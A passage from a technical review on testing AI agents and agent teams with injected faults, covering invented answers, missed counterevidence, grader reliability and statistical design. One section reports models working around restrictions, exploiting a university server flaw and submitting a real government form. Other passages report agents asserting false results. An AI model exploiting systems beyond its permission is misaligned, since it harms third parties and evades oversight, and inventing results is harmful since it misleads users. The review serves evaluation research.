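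Agents invented answers most often when a tool returned incomplete data, doing so in 38.3% of runs. In one case, an agent added up half the rows of a table and reported a total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When a file was locked, agents were correct in only 6.6% of runs but failed honestly in 78.1%. The locked file is the worse fault by success rate, but incomplete data led to false answers more than twice as often.

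Kaynar and colleagues checked whether the content of the tool's result caused agents to invent answers by changing only what the tool returned, keeping the tool and the moment of injection the same. Agents invented answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty result and 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal.

Most agents apparently didn't notice that the data were damaged. In 91% of the runs where a partial or malformed result occurred, they repeated the affected call at most once. The 38.3% figure may be too low, because it covers all planned runs. The partial-data fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it was triggered, for example because the result had only one row.

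### Workarounds that nobody authorised

An agent may also overcome a fault by taking an action it isn't permitted to take. In October 2026, Anthropic published an account of its Claude models taking unintended actions on outside websites during evaluations and internal use. It attributed most of this behaviour to persistence, meaning Claude worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a case in which a university's public analysis tool failed while Claude Mythos Preview was using it. The model found a security flaw in a script on the university's server and exploited it to run commands there and finish its calculations. In another case, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident.

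No one injected these faults, but the first case shows what a test could miss. The model noticed the error, obtained the missing result and completed the task, so a test that scored only detection, repair and success could record a full recovery. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The same behaviour could be much more harmful in a system that controls payments or medical records.

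Rewarding success alone can also encourage such workarounds. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, Anthropic is removing or fixing training environments that reward models for getting around tool restrictions. A developer who picks the agent team with the highest success rate under faults may unknowingly favour the same behaviour.

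To detect it, the tester can list the permitted actions before the experiment and compare them with the trace and with the receiving system's own records. Xu did this for actions without valid authorisation. The simplest version of the software carried out all 100, while every version that checked permission before acting blocked them all.

These checks can lower the recovery rate in the worked example. If 6 of the alert team's 78 recoveries involved a duplicate order and another 5 involved an action the team wasn't allowed to take, only 67 acceptable recoveries would remain, and the rate would fall from 41.1% to 35.3%. The tester should look for the same harm in the other 112 runs, because a team that fails the task can also place a duplicate order.

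## Checking that the agents could have noticed the fault

An agent can detect a false statement only if it can see contradicting evidence. If the Verifier receives a wrong book title and has no way to learn the right one, it hasn't failed by accepting the title. Counting this run as a miss in the detection rate would mix agents that never saw the evidence against a fault with agents that saw it and ignored it. To separate the two, a tester needs to know what each agent had seen when it first relied on the false information.

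### A change that never happened

*SSCBench* provides a procedure for this check, designed for single agents that use tools. In its main example, an airline customer asks an agent to change a reservation. The injector blocks the change but lets the booking tool return its normal success message. The agent can discover the fault by calling a second tool that displays the current reservation.

In one run, the agent tells the customer that the change went through and reads the reservation only afterwards. In another, it reads the reservation first but still tells the customer the same thing. The message is false in both runs, but the agent ignores evidence against it only in the second.

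The procedure looks for four events in each trace:

- **Fault delivery**: the false information reaches the agent.
- **Arrival of counterevidence**: the agent has received enough information to show that the false information is false.
- **First use**: the agent sends a message or makes a tool call that depends on the affected fact, whether or not it gets the fact right.
- **Adoption**: the agent treats the false information as true. Using it only to check it doesn't count.

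Counterevidence is early if it arrives before first use, late if it arrives afterward, and absent if it never arrives during the run. First use doesn't depend on adoption, so the tester can also classify runs in which the fault didn't fool the agent.

A record counts as counterevidence only if it comes from a source at least as authoritative as the false message, concerns the same item and request, and contains information that the injector hasn't altered. Combined with what the agent already knows, it must also be enough to contradict the false message. For example, one fault in the shopping tasks changed the option of an item in a customer's order. The product catalogue lists the correct options for every variant, but it contradicts the order only once the agent has seen which variant the customer bought.

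The researchers included a case only if they could show that a permitted sequence of actions would give the agent counterevidence before first use. They selected 120 such cases, 30 for each of four faults. "Absent" therefore means that the agent could have obtained the evidence but didn't.

### Which agents saw the contradiction in time

Five models worked on airline and shopping tasks from τ-bench, for a total of 1,191 runs with a fault. A model received a fault only in tasks that it had first solved without one. Three of the models ran each case three times, but the main results use only the first run. For the reservation change that never happened, these were:

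| Model | Runs | Early | Late | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| All runs | 141 | 57 | 27 | 57 |
| Runs that adopted the fault | 101 | 17 | 27 | 57 |

The agents adopted the fault in 101 of 141 runs (72%), but they ignored contrary evidence less often than that. Of the 57 runs with early counterevidence, they ignored it and adopted the fault in 17 (30%). They adopted the fault in all of the other 84 runs, where counterevidence either appeared only after they had first used the fault (27 runs) or never appeared (57 runs).

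DeepSeek-V4-Pro adopted the fault in all 30 of its runs and GPT-5.6 Luna in only one of 29. Most of this difference comes from whether the model read the reservation again. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw the contradiction, so the test doesn't show how it would have responded. Failing to check is also a weakness, but a developer can address it by programming the software to read the record after every change. That wouldn't help an agent that ignores what it reads.

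Agents checked much less often after a small change to the interface. In 115 matched pairs of runs with four of the models, the researchers removed a cue to read the reservation again. Without the cue, agents reread it in 18 runs, down from 61, and never before first use. Adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115.

In another check, the researchers made the stored reservation match the false confirmation. The agents then adopted the false confirmation in all 56 runs, up from 47, which suggests that the mismatch had kept them from adopting it in the other nine.

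The category can also change when the same model repeats the same case. This happened in 11 of the 89 groups of repeated runs, so a tester has to classify each run separately.

### Contradictions that agents see and miss

For two of the other faults, the counterevidence arrived in the same tool result as the false information, so agents received it early in every run. One fault changed the date of a return flight to one that was impossible given the outbound date in the same reservation. Agents adopted the false date in all 149 runs. The other fault changed the payment type on a reservation but left the payment's identifier, which contradicted the new type, intact. Agents adopted the false type in 89 of 150 runs. These are real failures to detect the faults, because the agents had all the information they needed.

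An agent's final position doesn't reliably show what happened earlier. In 14 of the 17 runs where the agent accepted the false confirmation despite early counterevidence, it still maintained at the end that the change had gone through. When the counterevidence came late, the agent had dropped the claim by the end in 26 of 27 runs. A grader who read only the last message would rate the second group as much better, although its agents had also relied on the false confirmation. Dropping the claim doesn't undo what an agent did before then.

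In some tasks, agents have almost no chance of detecting a fault. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) compared arithmetic problems with chemistry questions, again using single agents. In both tasks, the agents had a calculator that sometimes returned a wrong result. They could redo the sums in the arithmetic problems, and the five models tested on both tasks used the wrong result in only 11% of the cases that could be decided. In the chemistry questions, which involve long decimal numbers, they used it in 63%. The injected errors also differed between the tasks, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

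The chemistry agents also looked up the energies of molecules. When the lookup returned a wrong value, they used it in 681 of 702 cases (97%), and they repeated the lookup in only 2 of 718. Adeniji and colleagues attribute this to the task, since the agent has nothing to compare a retrieved energy with. However, each call had only a 15% chance of a fault, so a second lookup would usually have returned a different value. Like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agents had not seen a contradiction but could have found one.

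### When the Worker can see the contradiction and the Verifier cannot

A single agent has one history containing everything it has seen, while each agent in a team has its own. The points below about teams are inferred from the single-agent results, not from experiments on teams.

Suppose the Worker reads a page with the correct book title, and the injector replaces the title in the Worker's message to the Verifier with a false one. Neither agent can notice the fault, because the Worker never sees the altered message and the Verifier never sees the page. A tester who treated the trace as a single history would still classify the counterevidence as early and count a missed detection.

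The tester should therefore locate the four events for each agent separately. For the Verifier, first use is the moment it approves the evidence. What its approval means depends on what it received:

| What the Verifier has | Counterevidence | Meaning of an approval |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong title, and no way to ask for more | Out of reach | The team's design gave it no chance |
| The wrong title, and access to the page | Obtainable | It didn't check |
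| The wrong title, and a passage from the page with the correct one | Early | It overlooked a contradiction |

A developer would respond differently to each case. The Verifier in the first row needs a tool or a second source, and a better model wouldn't help it. In the Flat team, the Decision agent could compare the Verifier's version with its own direct copy and notice the difference.

The same distinction affects which agent is blamed for a failed run. When one agent makes an error and a verifier that was supposed to catch it doesn't, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the verifier, because the team could still have recovered until then. This is reasonable in the second and third rows of the table, but in the first row it would blame the verifier for missing something it couldn't have known.

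### Reading detection from a trace

These classifications require reading the traces. When there are thousands of runs, a program or a language model usually does this, and its reliability depends on what it has to judge.

Graders are fairly reliable when they judge whether a whole run succeeded. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three people independently judged 100 runs of agents that work with images and tools, and their average agreement was a Cohen's kappa of 0.78. Labels for an agent's behaviour can also be reliable. Jia and colleagues found a kappa of 0.94 between GPT-5 and human graders, but they gave GPT-5 a list of behaviours for each type of fault, with definitions and examples. For a false fact, the options included ignoring it, accepting it fully, and detecting it and looking for the correct information.

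Other labels are less consistent. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people marked which of 17 types of error occurred in agents' work on reasoning tasks. Their kappa was 0.47, and a language model agreed with them about as well (0.54). In Adeniji and colleagues' study, two annotators judged whether an agent had verified a result. They agreed on 30 of 40 traces, but their kappa was only 0.29 because much of that agreement would be expected by chance. When the same annotators judged whether the agent had recovered from the fault, they agreed in all 20 cases that both could decide.

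Verification is hard to label because an agent can correct an error without visibly checking the result. In one of Adeniji and colleagues' traces, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and the agent continued with 6 without repeating the calculation or mentioning the discrepancy. A program that looks for repeated calls records no check here, and it's unclear whether the agent noticed the error or simply did the multiplication itself. The program also mistakes repeated calls by an agent stuck in a loop for checks. In 12 of its 14 disagreements with a human reviewer, the program credited a check that the reviewer didn't recognise.

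When agents work in teams, a grader can also mistake an agent that reports a teammate's error for one that has adopted it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) studied teams of three agents that planned a trip. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. When the agents could read each other's full messages, the share of facts that a language model grader marked as wrong rose from 29% to 55%. This rise does not necessarily mean that the error was spreading, because the grader marked every statement that contradicted the facts, including a warning that the booking agent had the wrong city.

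Three other language models then distinguished between claiming a wrong value and reporting that someone else had claimed it. In 49 of 50 messages, the booking agent's teammates only attributed the wrong city to another source, and they never claimed it themselves. The share of facts on which the agents themselves made a false claim did not clearly increase. No human has checked these labels yet, and later trials with other graders gave mixed results. Even so, a tester should ask graders whether the agent itself claims the false value, because an agent that reports the fault has to mention that value.

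### Why the first error is harder to find

To tell whether counterevidence came in time, a grader has to find the step where the agent first relied on the fault. *SSCBench* compared automated graders with human labels for 120 faulted runs. The comparison included the program from *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), which derives rules for a task, checks each step against them, and gives the violations to a language model to identify the critical step.

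The F1 score in the table combines the share of the grader's reported adoptions that are correct with the share of real adoptions that it finds. A perfect score is 1. The last column shows the false alarms in runs where the agent received the fault but didn't adopt it.

| Grader | F1 for adoption | Exact first step | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without a description of the fault | 0.64 | 34% | 15 of 22 |
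| Language model with a description | 0.82 | 49% | 16 of 20 |
| AgentRx with a description | 0.82 | 51% | 16 of 30 |
| Rules learned from clean data | 0.77 | 0% | 29 of 32 |

The language model did better when it was given a description of the fault, but it still found the exact step in only about half of the runs. The false alarms suggest that graders often noticed the fault and assumed the agent had adopted it. This mistake would make a team that resists faults look as if it had adopted them.

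The graders' errors also depended on the counterevidence. AgentRx found 93% of adoptions when counterevidence was early and 90% when it was late, but only 9% when it was absent. Presumably neither the grader nor the agent could easily tell that the confirmation was false when nothing in the trace contradicted it. A tester using such a grader would have left most of the 57 runs without counterevidence out of the count of adoptions, and would have underestimated how often agents rely on false information without checking it.

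Labelling a behaviour is easier than finding its first occurrence. A grader can recognise that an agent accepted a false title from any message that repeats the title, but only one step is the first, and an answer that is off by one step is wrong. The rules learned from clean data never found the exact step, although they came within one step of it in 51% of runs. Finding the cause of a failure also requires judging what would have happened otherwise. Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, which a trace doesn't directly show.

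Naming the responsible agent is easier than naming the step, because an agent acts many times in a run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a grader can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. An automated grader named the right agent or component in 65.9% of Chen and colleagues' 220 failed runs and the right step in 30.3%. The runs came from two multi-agent systems and one single agent. Experts agreed less about the step (0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa) than about the agent (0.72).

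Agreement between several models can help, but models often disagree. For *ReCast* (2026), three leading models looked for the step that caused each of 1,496 failures. All three agreed on 766 (51%), and the researchers had to review 384 by hand.

### Finding an unknown fault

The hardest task is working out what went wrong without knowing which fault the tester injected. AgentChaos reports that its fixed rules identified the type of fault in about 52% of cases, and a language model did so in about 47%. For truncated replies, the figure was 4.3%.

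*When Agentic Executions Fail* presents AgentChaosBench, a separate collection of 275 traces from five multi-agent systems. In 250 of them, the researchers had injected one of ten faults, and the other 25 were clean. The best of five language models named the right fault first in 24.8% of the faulted traces, compared with about 9% for random guesses. It named the right component in 31% of the cases that had one, and both the fault and the component in 22%. Its results varied widely by fault:

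| Injected fault | Traces with the right fault among the model's top three guesses |
|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | 24 of 25 |
| Message between agents times out | 23 of 25 |
| Tool responds slowly | 11 of 25 |
| Task goes to the wrong agent | 10 of 25 |
| Tool returns altered content | 4 of 25 |
| Safety check lets a forbidden request through | 1 of 25 |

The grader has the same problem as the agents in the reservation task. A broken safety check records a pass, just as a working one does, and only someone who knows that the request was forbidden can tell them apart. Giving another model a clean run of the same task for comparison raised its detection rate for oversized responses by 55 percentage points, but didn't help it detect the broken safety check.

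A grader's verdict on a particular trace can also change between runs, even when its overall accuracy is stable. When the researchers ran the best model again on the same traces, 48% of its first choices changed, but its overall accuracy moved by less than a point.

A tester who injected the fault doesn't have to work this way. In *SSCBench*, three human reviewers knew which false statement the agent had received and what would contradict it. Working independently, all three found a step at which the agent first adopted the statement in 86 runs, and they chose the same step in 84 of them. The researchers' automated procedure also used this knowledge. It first collected every later mention of the affected fact, without labelling any value as false, and then judged whether the agent had relied on the false value. It agreed with the final human labels on whether the agent had adopted the statement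 in 111 of 120 runs. In 79 runs both the procedure and the labels identified a step, and in 75 of those it was the same one.

For the wrong book title, a program could list every message that contains either title. A grader could then judge whether each agent asserts the wrong one, questions it or only quotes it. The grader needs to know the two titles but not which team or model produced the trace. The trace must include what each agent received. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system from the traces, accuracy in finding the decisive step fell from 30% to 17%.

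## Deciding how many runs are needed and what to compare them with

The effect of a fault is the difference between how the same team performs with and without it. A tester therefore needs both clean and faulted runs, and enough of each to separate the fault's effect from ordinary variation between runs.

### Matching clean and faulted runs

The tester runs each task with and without the fault, keeping everything else the same, including the model, topology and injection code. The tester then repeats both kinds of run. Zhou and colleagues combined 100 tasks, three models, three topologies and seven conditions (one clean and six faulted), and ran each combination three times. That makes 18,900 runs, of which 2,700 were clean.

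Measuring how much the results vary when nothing is wrong requires running each task more than once without a fault, even though the extra runs cost money. Suppose a team of agents solves a task in 70% of attempts. Two clean runs will have different outcomes 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If a clean run and a faulted run differ 45% of the time, the fault has probably changed very little.

The tester can also use repeated clean runs to check the analysis, by labeling half of them "faulted" and calculating the effect of this imaginary fault. The result should be close to zero. If it isn't, the method of analysis is producing a false effect.

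### Tasks that the team solved by luck

Some studies count only the tasks that the agents solved in a run without injected faults. If each task had only one such run, this selection makes harmless faults look harmful.

Suppose a team always solves 50 of 100 tasks and has a 50% chance of solving each of the others. On average, two clean runs would go like this:

| | Tasks always solved | Tasks solved half the time | Total |
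|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Solved in the first run | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Solved in both runs | 50 | 12.5 | 62.5 |

In the second run, the team solves only 83.3% of the 75 tasks it solved in the first. If the second run had contained a harmless fault, the tester would have concluded that the fault made the team fail on 16.7% of those tasks. The actual reason is that the 75 tasks included 25 that the team had solved by luck, and it didn't solve all of those again.

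Keeping only tasks that the team solved in three clean runs would only reduce the false loss to 5.6%. Comparing all the tasks is better, because their success rate is 75% with and without the harmless fault. A tester who wants to focus on solvable tasks can use one clean run to select them and another for the comparison. Both the new clean run and the faulted run would then succeed in 83.3% of cases.

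The size of the false loss depends on how consistent the team is. If ρ is the team's true probability of solving a task, the expected score with a harmless fault is:

average of ρ² / average of ρ

This equals 100% if the team always solves the same tasks and never solves the others. Its lowest possible value is the team's ordinary success rate, which occurs when every task has the same ρ. The false loss therefore can't exceed 100% minus that rate, apart from chance variation in the measurements.

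### Which single-run effects are too large to be noise

The robustness score that Jia and colleagues use has this problem because it selects tasks by a single clean run. Their published success rates show how large the false loss could be. In Camel, the third team in the table, one agent instructs a second, in this case to shop on a website.

| Team and model | Success rate without faults | Largest possible false loss |
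|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, GPT-5 | 99.0% | 1.0 points |
| MetaGPT, DeepSeek-V3 | 89.0% | 11.0 points |
| Table-Critic, GPT-5 | 87.0% | 13.0 points |
| Table-Critic, DeepSeek-V3 | 78.3% | 21.7 points |
| Camel, GPT-5 | 37.8% | 62.2 points |
| Camel, DeepSeek-V3 | 33.0% | 67.0 points |

The biggest losses are far too large to be explained by luck in the clean runs. When one agent was ordered to trust another blindly, MetaGPT collapsed, as did Table-Critic with GPT-5, and Camel's score fell to 0%. MetaGPT also lost heavily when instructions were contradictory or vague, and with DeepSeek-V3 it fell to 43.84% when it received plans that no agent could carry out.

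Many of the smaller effects might be due to chance. MetaGPT scored above 93% with communication faults, but when it ran on DeepSeek-V3, it could have scored as low as 89% by chance with a fault that had no effect. Table-Critic with DeepSeek-V3 scored 91.05% when one agent had conflicting roles, which is well within the range expected for a fault with no effect.

When critical information was missing, Camel scored about 67%, compared with more than 90% for MetaGPT. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to MetaGPT's shared message pool, where agents can look up what they missed. They may be right, but Camel solves so few of its tasks that ordinary inconsistency between runs could account for its entire loss of about a third. A second set of clean runs would show whether it does.

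Zhou and colleagues' clean-conditional loss probably overstates the damage somewhat for the same reason. They repeated their comparison of topologies on all runs with known outcomes, including those whose paired clean run had failed, and the Flat team still did better than the others.

### A ratio that cannot exceed 1

Rabanser and colleagues cap their fault robustness ratio at 1, which also makes harmless faults look harmful on average, even though they don't select tasks in this way.

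Suppose an agent's accuracy is 60% without faults, and an injected fault doesn't change it. By chance, the faulted runs give 54% in one experiment and 66% in another. The ratios of faulted to fault-free accuracy are 0.9 and 1.1, which correctly average 1. Capping the ratios at 1 lowers the average to 0.95, because it reduces the 1.1 to 1 but leaves the 0.9 as it is.

If the ratio is normally distributed around 1, the cap lowers its average by about 0.4 times its standard deviation. The bias is therefore largest where the ratio varies most, which is on benchmarks with few tasks and for agents with low accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues' airline benchmark had only 26 tasks. They apply the same cap to their scores for altered data formats and reworded instructions, so all three parts of the robustness score have this bias.

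A tester can avoid it by reporting the uncapped ratio with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. Rabanser and colleagues' error bars are narrower, extending one standard error in each direction, which covers the true value only about 68% of the time.

### More tasks or more repetitions

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the true one. It depends on how much the tasks differ and on how much repeated attempts at the same task differ. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, combine the two in a formula for a test with M tasks and N runs per task:

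variance of the average = (τ² + w / N) / M

Here τ² is the variance of the true success probabilities across tasks, and w is the average of ρ(1 − ρ), the variance of a single attempt at a task. The standard error is the square root of the result.

If a test uses 50 tasks, with τ² = 0.06 and w = 0.12, the standard error is 6.0 percentage points with one run per task. These values fit a team with an average success rate of about 76%. Five runs per task reduce the standard error to 4.1 points, but even unlimited runs would leave 3.5 points, because repeating the same tasks doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how the team would do on tasks outside the sample.

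For estimating average success across a wide range of tasks, adding new tasks is a better use of money than repeating the same ones. With 250 runs, running 50 tasks five times each gives a standard error of 4.1 points, while running 250 tasks once each gives 2.7 points. But a tester who runs each task only once can't calculate pass^k or measure how much results ordinarily vary between runs of the same task.

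A common mistake is to treat every run as a separate task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs on each of 20 tasks, with an average success rate of 48%. The correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, but treating the 400 runs as independent gave 2.5. That error would narrow the 95% interval from about ±14 points to about ±5.

The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the tasks the tester cares about. If the tester cares only about the tasks in the benchmark, the τ² term drops out, and enough repetitions can make the estimate as precise as the tester likes. Adding more tasks of the same kind or more repetitions can't correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

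### Why using the same tasks helps

A fault-injection test compares two averages, each with a standard error. If the clean and faulted runs use different tasks, one group may contain harder tasks by chance. Using the same tasks removes this source of error, because a task that is hard without the fault is usually hard with it too.

For matched tasks, the formula becomes:

variance of the difference = (τ_d² + 2w / N) / M

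Here τ_d² is the variance of the fault's effect across tasks, and w is assumed to be the same with and without the fault. If the fault reduces every task's success probability by the same amount, τ_d² is zero. The example with 50 tasks then gives these standard errors for the difference, in percentage points:

| Runs per task in each condition | Different tasks | Same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
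| 5 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 5.1 | 1.5 |

Repeating runs reduces the standard error much more when the conditions being compared use the same tasks. Going from one run to 20 reduces it by almost 80% with the same tasks and by about 40% with different ones.

Milletarì and Kundu's data show how much it can matter to compare systems on the same tasks, although they compare two versions of a model in single agents and inject no faults. On 98 retail tasks, the model solved 64.0% before further training and 67.9% afterwards, with standard errors of 4.1 and 4.2 points. If the two versions had worked on different tasks, the standard error of the difference would have been 5.9 points, and the 3.9-point gain could easily have been due to chance. Because the tasks were the same, the standard error was only 0.8 points, and the gain was almost five times as large.

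Matching helps less when a fault affects some tasks far more than others, which is common. Suppose a fault makes the team fail half of all tasks and has no effect on the rest, and the team always succeeds without it. With a random sample of 50 tasks, the estimated loss has a standard error of about 7 points, however often the tester repeats each run. In such cases the tester needs more tasks and should report the loss separately for each kind of task.

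### From the smallest important loss to the number of runs

The number of runs needed depends on how small a loss the tester needs to detect. A design usually has an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 2.8 standard errors (the sum of 1.96 and 0.84, two constants in the sample-size formula). In the matched example with five runs per task on each side, the standard error is 3.1 points, so this loss is about 8.7 points. Detecting a loss of 5 points would take about 150 tasks instead of 50.

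Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many times a developer would have to run all 500 of their coding tasks to detect a difference between two agents. They used a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs of the benchmark, the median in their experiments:

| True difference | Benchmark runs per agent |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 5 points | 2 |
| 10 points | 1 |

These numbers of runs give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a 95% chance of detecting a two-point difference, the developer would need 15 runs instead of nine. With 50 similar tasks instead of 500, the scores would vary about three times as much, and an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference would take about 90 runs. All these figures apply only to comparisons on the same set of tasks, because the standard deviation doesn't include variation between tasks.

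A tester can detect the largest fault effects with far fewer runs than this. A handful of tasks is enough to show that blind trust ruins MetaGPT's performance, but not that a communication fault lowers its score by two points.

### When no failure occurs

If a team survives a fault in every run, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. Milletarì and Kundu point out that this doesn't prove the true failure rate is zero.

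A tester who sees no failures in 300 independent runs can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1%, because if the rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, when no run fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of runs, so a bound of 0.1% requires 3,000 runs without a failure.

Small experiments leave much higher failure rates possible, even when every run succeeds. In several of Zhou and colleagues' tests of protective measures, all 18 runs succeeded. The exact upper bound on the failure rate for 18 successful runs is 15%, so these measures could still fail in about one run out of seven.

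The bound also assumes that the runs are independent. If the 300 runs are three repetitions of each of 100 tasks, and failure depends mostly on the task, they provide little more evidence than 100 independent runs, for which the bound is 3%. If all 300 runs use the same task, the bound applies only to that task.

*ReliabilityBench* uses 1,280 runs in total and notes among its limitations that tight intervals for the rates of rare failures may require more than 10,000. Even if 10,000 runs produced no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 0.03%.

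### Resampling whole tasks

The formulas above need estimates of the variances. A tester can also obtain an interval directly from the data with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the experiment by drawing from the existing results at random. Zhou and colleagues drew whole tasks. For a test with 100 tasks, the procedure is:

1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the original 100, allowing the same task to appear more than once.
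2. Keep all the runs of each task drawn, both clean and faulted.
3. Calculate the loss from these runs.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the losses.

Drawing individual runs instead would treat three repetitions of a task as three separate tasks and make the interval too narrow. When every run succeeds, even drawing whole tasks doesn't help, because every new sample has the same perfect score. The tester then needs the bound from the previous section.

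For paired comparisons, Zhou and colleagues used a sign-flip test. They calculated the difference between the two conditions for each task. If the conditions are equivalent, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so the test flips the signs at random many times and recalculates the average each time. The p-value is the share of these averages at least as far from zero as the original average. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 5%.

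This test needs at least six tasks to produce a significant result, however many times the tester runs each one. With five tasks, there are 32 possible combinations of signs. Even if the fault makes all five tasks worse by the same amount, two of those combinations are as extreme as the real result, so the p-value is 6.25%.

### Testing many faults at once

A tester who examines 15 harmless faults, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 54% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect if the tests are independent. Jia and colleagues studied 15 fault types in three teams with two models, so some of their scores will look unusual by chance, even though they couldn't inject every fault into every team.

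Zhou and colleagues used the Holm method to correct for this. With 15 p-values, the tester sorts them from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14, and so on. The tester stops at the first p-value above its threshold and treats that result and all later ones as unproven. This limits the chance of any false alarm among the 15 tests to at most 5%.

The correction covers only the tests that the tester includes. Zhou and colleagues applied it separately within each of their five groups of tasks and each type of measure. If all the faults were harmless, the chance of at least one false alarm across five independent groups could still reach 23% for a single measure.

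Ranking faults is risky for the same reason, because the fault that comes last is often one that was also unlucky. *ReliabilityBench* tested three fault types and a mixture of them in single agents, with 80 runs each:

| Fault | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts | 79 of 80 | 98.75% |
| Partial responses | 78 of 80 | 97.50% |
| Mixture | 77 of 80 | 96.25% |
| Rate limits | 75 of 80 | 93.75% |

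The study provides only weak evidence for its conclusion that rate limits do the most damage. The largest gap in its table, between timeouts and rate limits, would arise by chance about one time in five if the two faults were equally harmful. The study also suggests that a mixture of faults may help agents adapt, because the mixture did less harm than rate limits alone, but those two results differ by only two runs. The one-in-five figure treats the 80 runs as independent, although they came from only 20 tasks, so the evidence is probably even weaker than that figure implies.

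### Two designs compared

Zhou and colleagues' design is much better suited to measuring a fault's effect than *ReliabilityBench*'s. It has 100 tasks with three repetitions per condition, while *ReliabilityBench* has 20 tasks with two. With the variances from the example above, the standard error for one team under one fault would be about 3.2 points in the larger design and 7.7 in the smaller one. Zhou and colleagues also calculated intervals and corrected for multiple tests, while *ReliabilityBench* did neither.

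Too few repetitions can make a team look consistent when it isn't. If a team has a 50% chance of solving a task, two attempts will have the same outcome half the time. Three attempts will all have the same outcome 25% of the time, and five will 6% of the time. Three repetitions are enough to estimate an average over 100 tasks, but they give only a rough estimate for any single task.

Some of *ReliabilityBench*'s findings have stronger support than its ranking of faults. When it made the instructions harder by rewording them and adding distractions, the success rate of agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 155 of 160 runs to 141 of 160, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The evidence for a difference between its two agent designs is weaker. A simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%), and one that reflects on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52 (67%). If the two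 designs were equally good at recovering, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in eight.

### Spending a limited budget

The resources needed for a run vary widely. All 1,280 runs in *ReliabilityBench* cost less than $10 in total. The tasks were short, using about 2,500 tokens per run, and the models were cheap even in 2024. Bjarnason and colleagues' coding agents used about 426,000 tokens per run, some 170 times as many, and the two models they hosted themselves took about 3,500 hours of GPU time.

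The number of runs in a full design also grows quickly. Testing 15 faults on 100 tasks, with three models, three topologies and three repetitions, takes 40,500 faulted runs but only 2,700 clean runs, because every fault can share the clean ones. Extra clean runs are especially useful because each one improves the comparison for all 15 faults. They also reduce the risk of a set of clean runs that happens to go unusually well, which would make every fault look harmful.

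When several groups are compared with one control group, a standard rule is to give the control group √F times as many runs as each of the F other groups. With six faults and three runs per task for each fault, this means about seven runs per task without faults. The rule assumes that runs with and without faults use the same resources and that their results vary equally, so it is only a starting point.

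The tester can reduce the number of runs further by working in two stages. A small pilot with every fault shows which ones do obvious damage and gives estimates of τ² and w for planning. The tester then chooses the faults whose effects need to be measured precisely, fixes the number of runs in advance, and tests those faults with new runs. Reusing the pilot runs would bring back the selection problem, because the tester chose the faults partly because of those runs' results. Adding runs until a difference becomes significant is also misleading, since each repeated significance test is another chance for a false positive.

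## Comparing agent structures, models and protections

Fault-injection tests can also help a developer choose between designs that differ in their topology, in the model that runs the agents, or in the protections that catch and repair faults. Published comparisons of topologies appear to contradict one another, and developers have tested most protections mainly on the faults they designed them to handle.

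### Two opposite rankings

Huang and colleagues found that hierarchies cope best when one agent makes mistakes, while Zhou and colleagues found that a flat team copes best when messages go wrong:

| Topology | Average score lost with a faulty agent | Runs that succeed despite a message fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 23.7 points | 3.3% |
| Hierarchy | 5.5 points | 3.2% |
| Flat | 10.5 points | 53.0% |

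The first column comes from teams running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so its exact values are now mostly of historical interest. The paper's conclusion gives hierarchies larger losses than the column's 5.5 points, at 12.1% and 9.2% for its two injection methods. The 5.5 points fit the paper's other figures better, because the losses for the three topologies then average 13.3 points, the same as the average for the four combinations of model and injection method.

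The two studies use the same names for different designs, so newer models alone don't explain their disagreement. Huang and colleagues define a chain as a structure where messages go one way, a flat group as one where all members exchange messages with each other, and a hierarchy as a combination of the two. Zhou and colleagues' Flat team isn't flat by this definition, because its evidence travels one way along two routes. Researchers also classify the same team differently, with Huang and colleagues calling Camel flat and Jia and colleagues describing it as linear.

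### Counting the versions that reach the final agent

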